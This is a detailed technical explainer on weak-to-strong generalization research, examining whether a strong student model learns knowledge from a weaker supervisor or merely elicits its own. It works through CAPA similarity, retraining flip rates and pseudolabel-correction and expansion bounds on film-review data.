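A student that guesses will score as dissimilar to any supervisor. If it gives both options a probability of 0.5, it agrees with the supervisor half of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is 0. The student could get this score even if it had the same knowledge as its supervisor on every item. Weak labels would then bring out that ability and produce a large gain. On another task, where the small classifier already works well, the two models could look more alike and the student would have less left to gain. Across such tasks, similarity and gain would be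 inversely correlated even if no knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student.

The supervisor could realistically be adding knowledge of its own, because in the experiments of Burns and colleagues a probe on the untouched model scored 10 points below full fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA can't capture latent knowledge in the student.

Controlling for the accuracy gap removes some of the problem, since a poorly elicited student also starts further behind its supervisor, but it doesn't control for how much room the student has to improve. If both models score 70% on one task and 95% on another, the accuracy gap is zero on both, yet the student can gain up to 30 points on the first and 5 on the second.

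Even when the student's ability shows clearly, a larger gain with less similar models could come from the supervisor's knowledge or from the student's own ability. In the table above, the number of questions that only the supervisor gets right rises by 30 from the first row to the last, and so does the number that only the student gets right. The two numbers must rise by the same amount if each model's accuracy stays fixed, because the difference between them is the difference in accuracy. When the models are less similar, the student therefore has more to learn from its supervisor, but it also has just as many additional correct answers of its own to keep. The confidence term that Goel and colleagues used in training encourages it to keep them.

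Error filtering would produce a similar pattern. In the theory of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), for example, the student's gain over its supervisor is larger when the two are less similar, because the student averages out more of the supervisor's random error.

An elicitation account can thus explain the raw correlation about as well as Goel and colleagues' account can, and it is consistent with similarity varying by task. The partial correlation fits their account somewhat better, but it is the weaker of the two results.

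### The excluded supervisors

The choice of supervisors may also have strengthened the correlation. Goel and colleagues dropped three weak models, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, because these made students worse on some tasks. (The paper also lists Llama-3.2-1B as a supervisor, but its detailed results have the 3B version instead.) The researchers also dropped the HellaSwag dataset, on which both weak and strong models often scored below 60%.

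Leaving these models out is defensible because the question was how students gain from supervisors that start ahead of them, but it also meant that the researchers selected on the outcome they wanted to explain. A supervisor that is close to guessing has a CAPA of about 0 with any student, by the same calculation as for a guessing student. If some of the excluded runs had such supervisors, those runs combined low similarity with a negative gain, the opposite of the reported pattern, and putting them back would weaken the correlation.

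They also suggest a limit to the advice one could draw from it, since a supervisor's difference from the student is useful only when it comes from knowing other things, not from knowing very little.

Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable. They call this an open problem. A useful experiment would keep the task and the student fixed and compare two equally accurate supervisors that make different mistakes. If labels only elicit what the student already knows, the student should do about equally well with either supervisor, unless one supervisor's mistakes are easier to copy. If the supervisor's own knowledge matters, the student should do better with the supervisor that is right where the student's ceiling is wrong. The answer matters in practice because Goel and colleagues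 also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Meanwhile, they tried the more direct approach of sorting the test questions by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling had each got them right.

### An easy skill from the supervisor, a hard one from pretraining

Theory offers some support for the view that the supervisor contributes something the student lacks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three ways a student can beat its teacher. Two involve regularization, penalties that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and are closer to error filtering than to added knowledge. The third is a division of skills between teacher and student.

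Their example is holding a sensible conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many other tasks, and vocabulary and grammar, which are easier to learn but specific to the language. A small model fine-tuned on the language might learn the vocabulary and grammar but not the reasoning. A large pretrained model can already reason, so it only needs to learn the language.

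In the mathematical version, an input is a list of $d$ normally distributed numbers, $x$, and each skill is a direction in $d$ dimensions. The correct label adds up one function of each skill:

$$y = \sigma_e(x^\top \beta_e) + \sigma_h(x^\top \beta_h)$$

The easy direction $\beta_e$ and the hard direction $\beta_h$ are orthogonal. A skill is easy if its function has a linear trend. With $\sigma_e(z) = z$, for instance, the labels increase steadily along $\beta_e$, and a learner can find that direction from a number of examples proportional to $d$. The function $\sigma_h(z) = z^2 - 1$ has no linear trend because it gives the same label at $z$ and $-z$.

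Training then goes as follows:

1. The teacher, a two-layer network, starts with random weights in its first layer and takes one gradient step on correct labels. Its weights now partly line up with $\beta_e$, but not with $\beta_h$.
2. The student is another two-layer network. Its first layer starts with random weights plus a component along $\beta_h$, which stands for what it learned in pretraining.
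3. The student takes one gradient step on the teacher's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that its weights now partly line up with $\beta_e$ and still line up with $\beta_h$.

The student ends up with both skills, although its teacher has only one. Unlike the student in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which starts with a small subspace that contains the right direction, this student has no prior information about $\beta_e$. It learns the easy skill entirely from the teacher.

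The teacher's knowledge of the easy skill isn't complementary in the strict sense, however. The teacher learned the skill from correct labels, and the strong model could presumably have learned it from them just as easily. A strong ceiling would then have both skills, and the teacher would know nothing that the ceiling doesn't. The theorem shows how a student can use what its supervisor learned in fine-tuning. It doesn't address Goel and colleagues' further claim that the supervisor also passes on knowledge from its own pretraining.

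The student's taking only one step also matters. The teacher's labels contain almost no trace of the hard skill, so a student that fitted them perfectly would have to stop using it. Moniri and Hassani warn that training for too long on these labels can make the student forget $\beta_h$. In a different model based on linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that this kind of loss caps performance, because the student matches the teacher's blind spots by discarding information it could have learned. The simulated student in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoided such forgetting, but it had the advantage of generating its own training inputs.

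The theorem describes the directions of the weights, not test error. A student whose weights line up with both skills can beat its teacher, but whether it does also depends on how its output layer uses them.

### Complementary knowledge in other settings

The clearest evidence that weaker models have knowledge that stronger ones lack comes from image classification. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede et al., 2023) compared 466 pairs of models that had all trained on ImageNet with correct labels. Even when the teacher was up to 20 points less accurate than the student, it was right on about 2% of images that the student got wrong, compared with 0.03% for a network with random weights. Part of the 2% may be luck, since two training runs of the same network would also differ on some images, but luck would not explain why the images tended to cluster in related classes. Transferring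 the knowledge was harder, and with ordinary training on the teacher's outputs, most students improved with fewer than 40% of teachers. The success rate rose to 92.5% when each student learned from the teacher only on images where the teacher gave the correct class a higher probability than a frozen copy of the student did, and from that copy on the rest. Even then, weaker teachers improved their students by only about 0.3 points.

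These students were already fully trained, so the result concerns what a supervisor can add when there is little latent ability left to elicit. It suggests that weaker models have a little complementary knowledge to contribute, but that training a student simply to imitate one often harms the student more than it helps.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) similarly reports that, in pretraining, a student language model can benefit from learning partly from the outputs of a teacher that is smaller or has trained on less text. But the benefit alone doesn't show that the teacher knew anything the student would not have learned anyway.

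No one seems to have directly replicated the similarity result on newer models. Later work has tended to take it as a starting point. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite it as a sign that accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing supervisors, and then prove something similar for students that learn by a linear rule. In their model, a supervisor's value depends on how much of its error the student can reproduce. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Li and Cai therefore agree with Goel and colleagues that a supervisor's value depends on the student, but their reason is that the student filters out errors. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice.

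Two other papers from 2026 appear to show the opposite, that teachers work better when they resemble their students. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) used answers from 30 teacher models to train six students on six tasks. Even among correct answers, training on those best matched to the student improved it more than training on the strongest teacher's. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that the best teachers for a student were those whose rewordings of a problem the student could predict most easily. Neither result contradicts the correlation with CAPA, because both papers measure how well the teacher's text suits the student, while CAPA measures shared mistakes. A supervisor could write in a way familiar to the student and still be right about different things.

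## Dividing test questions by which model knew the answer

If the supervisor passes on knowledge of its own, the student should be right on some questions that the supervisor gets right and the strong model gets wrong even at its ceiling. To test this, Goel and colleagues sorted each task's test questions into four groups, by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong model at its ceiling was right, and checked how often the trained student was right in each group.

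As usual, the supervisor trained on correct answers to the first half of the training questions and labelled the second half for the student. But the ceiling also trained on the first half. Since neither model had trained on the student's questions, Goel and colleagues could sort those questions in the same way. The table gives averages over 12 model pairs and 15 tasks.

| Who is right | Share of test questions | Student right, test questions | Student right, training questions |
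|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98% |
| Only the ceiling | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12% | 9% |

The shares are rough estimates calculated from three reported averages. The supervisor is right on 79.2% of test questions, the ceiling on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%. So only the ceiling is right on 10.0% of questions, and only the supervisor on 2.9%. With 5,000 test questions per task, those shares are about 500 and 145 questions, respectively.

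Goel and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as elicitation. The supervisor is wrong on these questions, so the student can't have copied the right answers from it, and the ceiling shows that a strong model can find them. They interpret the 42.2% as knowledge transfer. The supervisor and the ceiling learned from the same correct labels, so if only the supervisor gets a question right, it presumably learned something relevant in its own pretraining. The student can get that knowledge only through the weak labels.

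The bottom row of the table supports the first reading. On these questions the supervisor and the ceiling are both wrong, and the student corrects only 12% of the supervisor's errors, compared with 72% when the ceiling is right. If the student failed to copy a random share of its supervisor's errors, the two rates would be similar. So which errors the student corrects depends heavily on what a strong model can do. But this doesn't separate elicitation from error filtering, because the ceiling starts from the same pretrained model as the student, and both would tend to avoid supervisor errors that fit that model's representation badly.

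### From rates to points

The rates make the two effects look closer in size than they are, because one group is more than three times as large as the other. Multiplying each rate by its group's share gives a rough idea of what each group adds to the student's accuracy (this is not a calculation from the paper):

| Who is right | Calculation | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling | 76.3 × 0.972 | 74.2 |
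| Only the ceiling | 10.0 × 0.719 | 7.2 |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9 × 0.422 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 10.8 × 0.12 | 1.3 |

The total is 83.9, slightly more than the student's reported accuracy of 82.5%, because the rates are averages over tasks, and each task counts equally however many questions it has in the group. For example, if a group holds 2% of the questions in one task and 18% in another, and the student is right on 90% of the group in the first task and 60% in the second, the group adds 6.3 points on average. Multiplying the average share (10%) by the average rate (75%) gives 7.5 instead.

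Subject to that margin of error, the student gains about 8.5 points by correcting its supervisor's errors, and 7.2 of those points are on questions that the ceiling model gets right. It loses about 3.8 points on questions that the supervisor got right.

Questions that only the supervisor gets right account for 2.9 points, and none of the gain can come from them. The student keeps 1.2 of those points and loses the other 1.7, so the supervisor's own knowledge can only reduce the loss on these questions.

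The 1.2 points could count towards the student's 7.4-point gain over its own baseline, but only if the untrained student got these questions wrong, and the four groups don't show whether it did. The student may have been able to answer a question correctly before any training even if the ceiling gets it wrong after fine-tuning. Part of the gain over the baseline may also come from the first group, where both models are right. Goel and colleagues accept that the student's success there could come from either model's pretraining or from the correct labels that trained the supervisor.

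### What the training questions add

The student has seen the supervisor's labels for the training questions, so comparing its accuracy on training and test questions gives an estimate of how much a single label matters. On questions that only the supervisor gets right, the label is correct, and the student scores 17 points higher on training questions than on test questions (59% vs. 42%). On questions that only the ceiling gets right, the label is wrong, and the student scores 16 points lower on training questions (56% vs. 72%).

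This is good evidence that the student learns individual answers from the labels. The supervisor and the ceiling had seen neither set of questions, so chance differences between those two models should affect both sets equally. But the student learns wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and much of the effect is probably just the student memorizing particular questions. Goel and colleagues note that on new questions the student behaves more like the ceiling than like the supervisor.

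The three students also differ in how closely they follow their labels. Averaged over the four supervisors, their accuracies were:

| Student | Only ceiling right, test | Only supervisor right, test | Only ceiling right, training | Only supervisor right, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 47% | 50% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 41% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 38% | 62% | 54% |

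The student that scored highest on the questions only the supervisor gets right scored lowest on the questions only the ceiling model gets right. Each question has two possible answers, so when the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student's answer must match one of them. Copying the supervisor more often therefore raises the first score and lowers the second. A student that copied every supervisor label would score 100% on the first set without having learned when the supervisor is reliable.

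It is therefore more informative to compare how often the student sides with the supervisor when the supervisor is right and when it is wrong. On test questions where the supervisor and the ceiling disagree, the student sides with the supervisor 42% of the time when the supervisor is right and 28% when it is wrong. But a strong model that had never seen the supervisor's labels might show the same tendency, because some of the ceiling's errors are close calls that retraining could reverse.

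### How many answers change on retraining

Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many cases. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with 90% and 91% accuracy, which could disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

Goel and colleagues checked for this by training the supervisor and the strong model on correct answers to the second half of the data instead of the first. About 10 to 11% of predictions changed. They concluded that the student's 12% accuracy where both models are wrong could mostly be chance, since a changed answer to a yes-or-no question must be right if the old one was wrong. They considered 42% well above chance.

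However, the 10 to 11% rate is over all questions, and the relevant rate is the one for questions that the ceiling got wrong, which make up 13.7% of the test set. The two halves are random samples of about the same size, so there is no reason to expect retraining to lower accuracy. But if retraining changed 11% of both the wrong and the right answers, it would correct errors on 1.5% of test questions and introduce new ones on 9.5%, and accuracy would fall by 8 points. For accuracy to stay the same, the answers to about 5% of test questions must change from wrong to right and about 5% from right to wrong.

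Retraining alone would then correct about 5 of the ceiling's 13.7 points of error, or 36% to 40% of its mistakes. The student gets only about 2.5 of those 13.7 points right, including the 1.2 that Goel and colleagues credit to the supervisor. A flip rate of 5%, half of what they report, would be enough to produce all 2.5 points.

This assumes that the reported rate holds for the strong model across the whole test set. The supervisors are smaller and less accurate, and their answers may change more often than the strong model's. Other evidence suggests that the rate is about right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two image classifiers trained on separate samples disagree about as often as each one is wrong. By that rule, the ceiling's flip rate would be nearly 14%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*,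 warn that the rule depends on the models' probabilities being well calibrated, and that calibration can worsen as disagreement grows.

Studies in other settings also found that retraining changes many predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on resampled versions of nine chemistry datasets. Two networks trained on the same task differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy but disagreed on 8 to 22% of molecules. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found more disagreement between reruns on images that a model had misclassified than on images it had classified correctly.

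The closest figures for language tasks are in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, five times per task, changing only the random seed. Several of their tasks are among the 15 that Goel and colleagues used. Two runs gave different answers on about 2% of film-review sentences (SST-2), 5% of yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and 21% of questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC). These figures imply that a rerun corrected about a sixth of the errors on BoolQ and a third on WiC. Training on different data as well would probably change more answers. Because the rates vary so much between tasks, an average flip rate could be far off for any one of them.

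The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions than for the image classification described earlier. Roth and colleagues sorted images into 1,000 classes, so a model that changed a wrong answer at random would have about a 0.1% chance of picking the right one.

### The both-wrong group as a measure of chance

Goel and colleagues take 12% as the chance rate, which credits the supervisor with the other 30 percentage points of the 42%, or about 0.9 points of overall accuracy. But the both-wrong group probably understates the chance rate on the supervisor's questions, for two reasons.

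We should expect retraining the strong model to correct a larger share of its errors on questions that only the weak supervisor gets right than on questions that both models miss. A question that two models of different sizes both miss is probably hard or misleading, so a retrained strong model would probably miss it again. If the smaller model gets the question right, the strong model's error is more likely to be an accident of one training run.

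Second, the student learned from a supervisor that is wrong on every question in the both-wrong group, and probably on many similar training questions. Its labels would push the student towards the wrong answer. The 12% is then chance accuracy lowered by training on wrong labels, and a strong model retrained on correct labels would not have this problem.

If the 5 points of corrections were spread evenly across the ceiling's errors, a retrained strong model would correctly answer about 38% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, close to the student's 42%. If the corrections were concentrated on those questions, as the first reason suggests, the retrained model could do better on them than the student.

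Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, ran into the same problem when they looked for questions on which a smaller model beats a larger one. They tested BERT, an early language model, on whether one sentence follows from another. In a simple comparison, BERT-Base was right and the larger BERT-Large wrong on 4.5% of examples. But two copies of BERT-Base fine-tuned with different seeds disagreed on 8%, so each could be the only one right on up to about 4%. Most of that 4.5% could therefore have been noise.

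To separate real differences from chance, they pretrained each size of model ten times and fine-tuned each copy five times. They then compared the average accuracy of the two sizes on each example. To estimate how many differences would arise by chance, they compared groups that mixed large and small models. BERT-Base was truly better than BERT-Large on at least 1.2% of examples, and the much smaller BERT-Mini was better than BERT-Large on at least 4%. So smaller models can be better on particular questions, but comparing one run of each model is not a reliable way to find those questions.

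Some of these apparent advantages came from errors in the answer key. On examples that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong, Zhong and colleagues judged 9% of the labels to be wrong and another 17% debatable, compared with 5% and 5% on other examples. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the questions that only the supervisor gets right may also include some where the ceiling model gave the better answer.

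### The missing control

Researchers could settle much of this by training a second strong model. They would use the same settings and the half of the data that the supervisor labelled for the student, but replace the supervisor's answers with correct ones. They would then score the model on the same four groups of test questions.

If this second model were right on 15% of the questions that only the supervisor gets right, the supervisor's labels would be the likely source of the student's other 27 percentage points on those questions, or about 0.8 points of overall accuracy. If it were right on 40%, the labels would have added almost nothing. Goel and colleagues must already have trained models of this kind to measure the flip rate, so the control might need little or no new training.

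A second ceiling would also give a fairer measure of elicitation. The student misses 28% of the questions that the first ceiling gets right and the weak supervisor gets wrong. This figure may overstate how much ability the weak labels failed to bring out, because a second ceiling would miss some of these questions too. At the reported flip rate, it would get about 5 points' worth of the first ceiling's correct answers wrong, and many of these would probably be in this group. If it scored 75% on the group, the student's 72% would be nearly as good as the result of training on correct labels.

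The control would work only for test questions, because the second model would have trained on the correct answers to the student's training questions. It would be better still to train several copies of each model, as Zhong and colleagues did, and count a question as beyond the strong model only if most of its copies get it wrong. Scoring the untrained student on the four groups would show which of these answers it could already give.

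Until someone reports such a comparison, the 42% is weak evidence that the supervisor's own knowledge reaches the student on new questions. The large gap between 72% and 12% is much stronger evidence that the student corrects its supervisor mainly on questions a strong model can get right. Random flips would affect both figures, but they seem unlikely to explain the gap alone.

### A ceiling that combines both models

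Goel and colleagues also argue that the usual ceiling of 86.3% is too low. A student that could combine everything the supervisor and the strong ceiling model get right would score 89.2%, so they see more room for improvement than Burns and colleagues assumed.

The 89.2% counts a question as correct if either model is right, so a student choosing between their answers would have to choose correctly every time to reach it. The two models disagree on 12.9% of questions, and the ceiling is right in 78% of those disagreements (10.0 of the 12.9 points). The student would have to choose correctly more often than that to beat the ceiling. By the rough calculation above, the trained student takes the right side in about 65% of disagreements.

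Chance raises this kind of ceiling too. If two copies of the strong model were each right on 86.3% of questions and disagreed on 10 to 11%, at least one of them would be right on more than 91%. That is higher than the combined ceiling with the weak supervisor, even though the second copy adds no new source of knowledge. Averaging several copies might capture some of this extra accuracy, but getting all of it would require an answer key.

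When Roth and colleagues let their students learn from whichever model was more confident on each image, the results were about as good as when they used correct labels to choose the model. This approach is less promising when a supervisor is confidently wrong. A real application would also have no strong ceiling to compare with, because training one requires correct labels.

Li and Cai show that unlabelled data is sometimes not enough to determine how far to trust a supervisor. One of their examples has two supervisors and two possible sets of correct answers. The supervisors' labels and everything the student learns from them are identical in both cases. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case and the reverse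 in the second. Any method that sees no correct answers will choose badly in at least one case.

A small set of correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed depends on how the supervisors differ, not on the size of the student's representation. But this result applies to students that learn by a linear rule, with one fixed weight per supervisor. Reaching the 89.2% ceiling would require a separate decision on each question.

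## Pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion

The student corrects most of its supervisor's errors on test questions that a strong model can get right, even though it trained on the same supervisor's wrong labels for similar questions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this in terms of which examples the student treats as similar. The paper studies pseudolabel correction, in which the student is right on examples that the supervisor labelled wrongly, and coverage expansion, in which it is right on kinds of examples that the supervisor did not label.

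### One rule and two students

The weak supervisor is a rule based on two words. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. On IMDb, a set of 50,000 reviews, half of them positive, the rule labels only 6% of the reviews. Some of its labels are wrong, for instance when a reviewer calls watching the film "an incredible burden".

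Lang and colleagues trained two linear classifiers as students on these labels. One takes a bag of words, which counts each word in a review and ignores word order. The other takes the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. The table gives accuracies, averaged over five runs for the SentenceBERT student.

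| Reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, negative (4% of all) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Labelled, positive (2%) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Unlabelled, negative (46%) | none | 100% | 85.8% |
| Unlabelled, positive (48%) | none | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | none | 50.1% | 81.8% |
| All, after training on correct labels | none | 84.9% | 89.4% |

The bag-of-words student copied the rule exactly and called every other review negative. It could have done much better, since the same kind of classifier reaches 84.9% with correct labels. But the words "incredible" and "horrible" already predicted the weak labels perfectly, so using other words could not have lowered its training error.

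The SentenceBERT student can't pick out two words so easily, because its input represents the meaning of the whole text. It fitted the weak labels less well but was more accurate. It beat the rule by 6 points on the labelled negative reviews, and it was right on about 80% of the reviews the rule never labelled.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

To turn this into a theory, Lang and colleagues look at one true class at a time, such as all negative reviews, and call it class $i$. Write $y(x)$ for the correct label of an example $x$, $\tilde y(x)$ for its weak label and $f(x)$ for the student's answer. Then:

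- $S_i$ is the covered set, meaning the examples in the class that have a weak label, and $T_i$ is the uncovered set.
- $S_i^{good}$ and $S_i^{bad}$ are the covered examples with correct and wrong labels.
- $\alpha_i$ is the supervisor's error rate, the share of $S_i$ that lies in $S_i^{bad}$. The theory assumes that it is above 0 and below one half.
- $\text{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S_i)$ is the share of $S_i$ on which the student disagrees with the weak labels. Training tries to make this small. The student's true error is $\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i)$.

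The supervisor's errors are deterministic, because the rule always gives the same review the same label. The usual theory of noisy labels therefore doesn't apply, since it assumes that a random process flips some correct labels. An earlier upper bound on the student's error rate, derived for rule-based labels, doesn't help either, because it counts every uncovered example as an error. For a rule that covers 6% of reviews, this bound would be at least 94%.

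The theory also requires each example $x$ to have a neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x)$ of examples close to it. If $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ must be a neighbour of $x'$. The theorems hold for any neighbourhoods that satisfy this condition. For text, Lang and colleagues use paraphrases as neighbours.

A student is robust at $x$ if it gives every neighbour of $x$ the same answer as $x$. This condition is strict, since a different answer to even one odd paraphrase violates it. The average-case version allows different answers on up to a share $\eta$ of the neighbours. For example, if a student's answers to an example and a random neighbour of it differ 2% of the time, then at most 10% of examples can fail the average-case condition with $\eta = 20\%$.

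Expansion describes how well two sets mix. Sets $A$ and $B$ satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ has

$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

With $c = 0.75$, any subset that makes up 20% of $B$ must have neighbours in more than 15% of $A$. The number $q$ exempts very small subsets. The theorems require expansion only for subsets that a student of the given type could produce, such as the set of examples it gets wrong.

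### Why copying an error is costly

A simplified case shows the main idea. Suppose there are two possible labels and the student is robust everywhere. Suppose also that any subset making up a share $u$ of the wrongly labelled examples $S_i^{bad}$ has neighbours in at least a share $cu$ of the correctly labelled examples $S_i^{good}$. Let $u$ be the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies.

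1. The copied errors have neighbours in at least a share $cu$ of $S_i^{good}$.
2. The student gives these neighbours the same answer. They belong to the same class, so the answer is wrong for them too, and it contradicts their correct weak labels.
3. On the rest of $S_i^{bad}$, a share $1-u$, the student is right and therefore contradicts the wrong weak labels.

Adding up the disagreements gives

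$$\text{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S_i) \;\ge\; \alpha_i(1-u) + (1-\alpha_i)cu \;=\; \alpha_i + u\big[(1-\alpha_i)c - \alpha_i\big]$$

If $c$ is greater than $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$, the bracket is positive and every error the student copies worsens its fit to the weak labels. The student with the best fit therefore copies none of the errors, so training a student only to match the supervisor leads to the right answers.

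As an invented example, suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 negative reviews, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly, so $\alpha_i$ is 0.2. If $c$ is 0.75, it exceeds the required 0.25.

| Errors the student copies | Wrong labels it contradicts | Correct labels it contradicts, at least | Total disagreements, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

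Training may not find the best possible fit. But if the student ends up disagreeing with 240 labels, it can have copied at most 20 of the supervisor's errors. Copying 20 would force it to disagree with 60 correct labels, and its disagreements with the other 180 wrong labels bring the total to 240. The student is then wrong on at most 80 reviews (the 20 copied errors and the 60 correct labels it rejected), while its supervisor is wrong on 200.

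The same calculation shows when correction should fail. Suppose the 200 errors are all sarcastic reviews that the supervisor took for praise, and the student's representation puts sarcastic reviews close to each other and far from the rest. Then $c$ might be only 0.1. A student that copies all 200 errors could disagree with the supervisor on as few as 80 other reviews, so it would fit the supervisor's labels better than a student that is right everywhere, which disagrees on 200. It would then be wrong on 280 reviews and do worse than its supervisor. When errors fill a whole neighbourhood, few nearby labels are correct, so the student has little evidence against the errors. A student that recognizes sarcasm well could therefore copy this mistake more easily than one that doesn't.

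### The two bounds

The simplified case starts from the student's mistakes and relies on correctly labelled examples nearby. Wei and colleagues used a similar condition in 2020 for models that learn from pseudolabels. Lang and colleagues' result on pseudolabel correction starts instead from the examples the student gets right. If the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled examples, and $c$ is 0.8, it must also be right on at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones, because these are neighbours of examples it gets right and receive the same answer.

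For the exact statement, let $R(f)$ be the set of examples at which the student is robust and $\overline{R(f)}$ the rest. Suppose that the sets of examples in $S_i^{good}$ on which a student can be right and robust satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{bad}, S_i^{good})$, with $q < \tfrac34(1-2\alpha_i)$. Suppose also that

$$P\big(f(x) \ne \tilde y(x) \text{ or } f \text{ not robust at } x \mid S_i\big) \le \frac{1-\alpha_i+3c\alpha_i}{4}$$

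Then

$$\text{err}(f,y \mid S_i) \le \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i\big) + \text{err}(f,\tilde y \mid S_i) + \alpha_i\Big(1-\frac{3}{2}c\Big)$$

Without an assumption about neighbours, the student's true error could be as high as its disagreement with the weak labels plus the supervisor's error rate. Expansion lowers this limit by $\tfrac32 c\alpha_i$. The bound therefore guarantees that a fully robust student has a lower error rate than the supervisor if the student disagrees with less than a fraction $\tfrac32 c\alpha_i$ of the weak labels.

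The bound for coverage expansion needs two conditions on the uncovered set. The sets of robust mistakes in $T_i$ must satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{good}, T_i)$, and the sets of robust correct answers in $T_i$ must do so on $(S_i^{bad}, T_i)$. If the student also satisfies

$$\text{err}(f,\tilde y \mid S_i) + P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) < c(1-q-\alpha_i)$$

then

$$\text{err}(f,y \mid T_i) \le \Big(1+\frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\Big)P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) + \max\Big(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f,\tilde y \mid S_i) - c\alpha_i}{c(1-2\alpha_i)}\Big)$$

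A mistake on an uncovered example spreads to its correctly labelled neighbours, where it causes disagreements with the weak labels. A student with few disagreements can therefore have made only a few such mistakes. The term $c\alpha_i$ appears because correct answers also cause disagreements when they spread to wrongly labelled neighbours, and the bound doesn't treat these disagreements as student mistakes. Suppose that in the invented example there are 240 disagreements, the student is fully robust, $q$ is negligible, and $c$ is again 0.75 for both conditions. The student would then be wrong on at most 20% of the uncovered reviews.

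Both bounds also hold with average-case robustness, but they then need a stricter kind of expansion: the neighbourhood must stay large even after removing a share $\eta$ of the links between examples.

Lang and colleagues show that the ideal case, $c = 1$, occurs when the supervisor and the student use different features of each example, and the two sets of features are independent of each other within each class. The supervisor's errors within a class are then unrelated to the features the student uses.

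### Checking expansion on film reviews

Expansion is an assumption about real data, so Lang and colleagues tried to measure it. They used a language model to paraphrase each review without the words "incredible" and "horrible", which gave a neighbour in the uncovered set. They then had GPT-4 add whichever of the two words the original review lacked, which gave a neighbour with the opposite weak label. They used a classifier trained on correct labels to check that the paraphrases kept the original sentiment. They trained the SentenceBERT student five times on random samples and took the lowest expansion and the largest errors.

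| Covered reviews | Supervisor's error | Expansion $c$ | Disagreement with weak labels | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

These bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem. The theory guarantees correction for the negative reviews but not for the positive ones, and correction occurred only for the negative ones. The simplified argument leads to the same conclusion. It requires $c$ in the other direction to be above 0.12 for negative reviews and 0.49 for positive ones, and the measured values were 0.17 and 0.32.

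However, the 35% comes from the worst of five runs, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. On average, the student was 2 points more accurate than the rule on positive reviews, although the difference varied a lot between runs.

On the uncovered reviews, the error bounds were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the actual errors were 16% and 29%. Both bounds are well below the 50% error of random guessing.

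The true $c$ is the lowest value over every student the training method could produce. That is too hard to compute, so Lang and colleagues used the lowest of five values, which may be too high. They also left out the terms for examples at which the student isn't robust. This hardly matters for the covered negative reviews, since by their formula the student could fail to be robust on about a quarter of the reviews before the bound reached the supervisor's 11%.

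For the uncovered negative reviews, expansion towards correctly labelled reviews was only 0.16, so the theorem applies only if the student's disagreement with the weak labels and its non-robust share add up to less than about 14%. The disagreement alone was 12%, so the student would have to be robust on about 98% of these reviews, and nobody measured whether it was. The 37% bound is therefore much weaker evidence than the other three.

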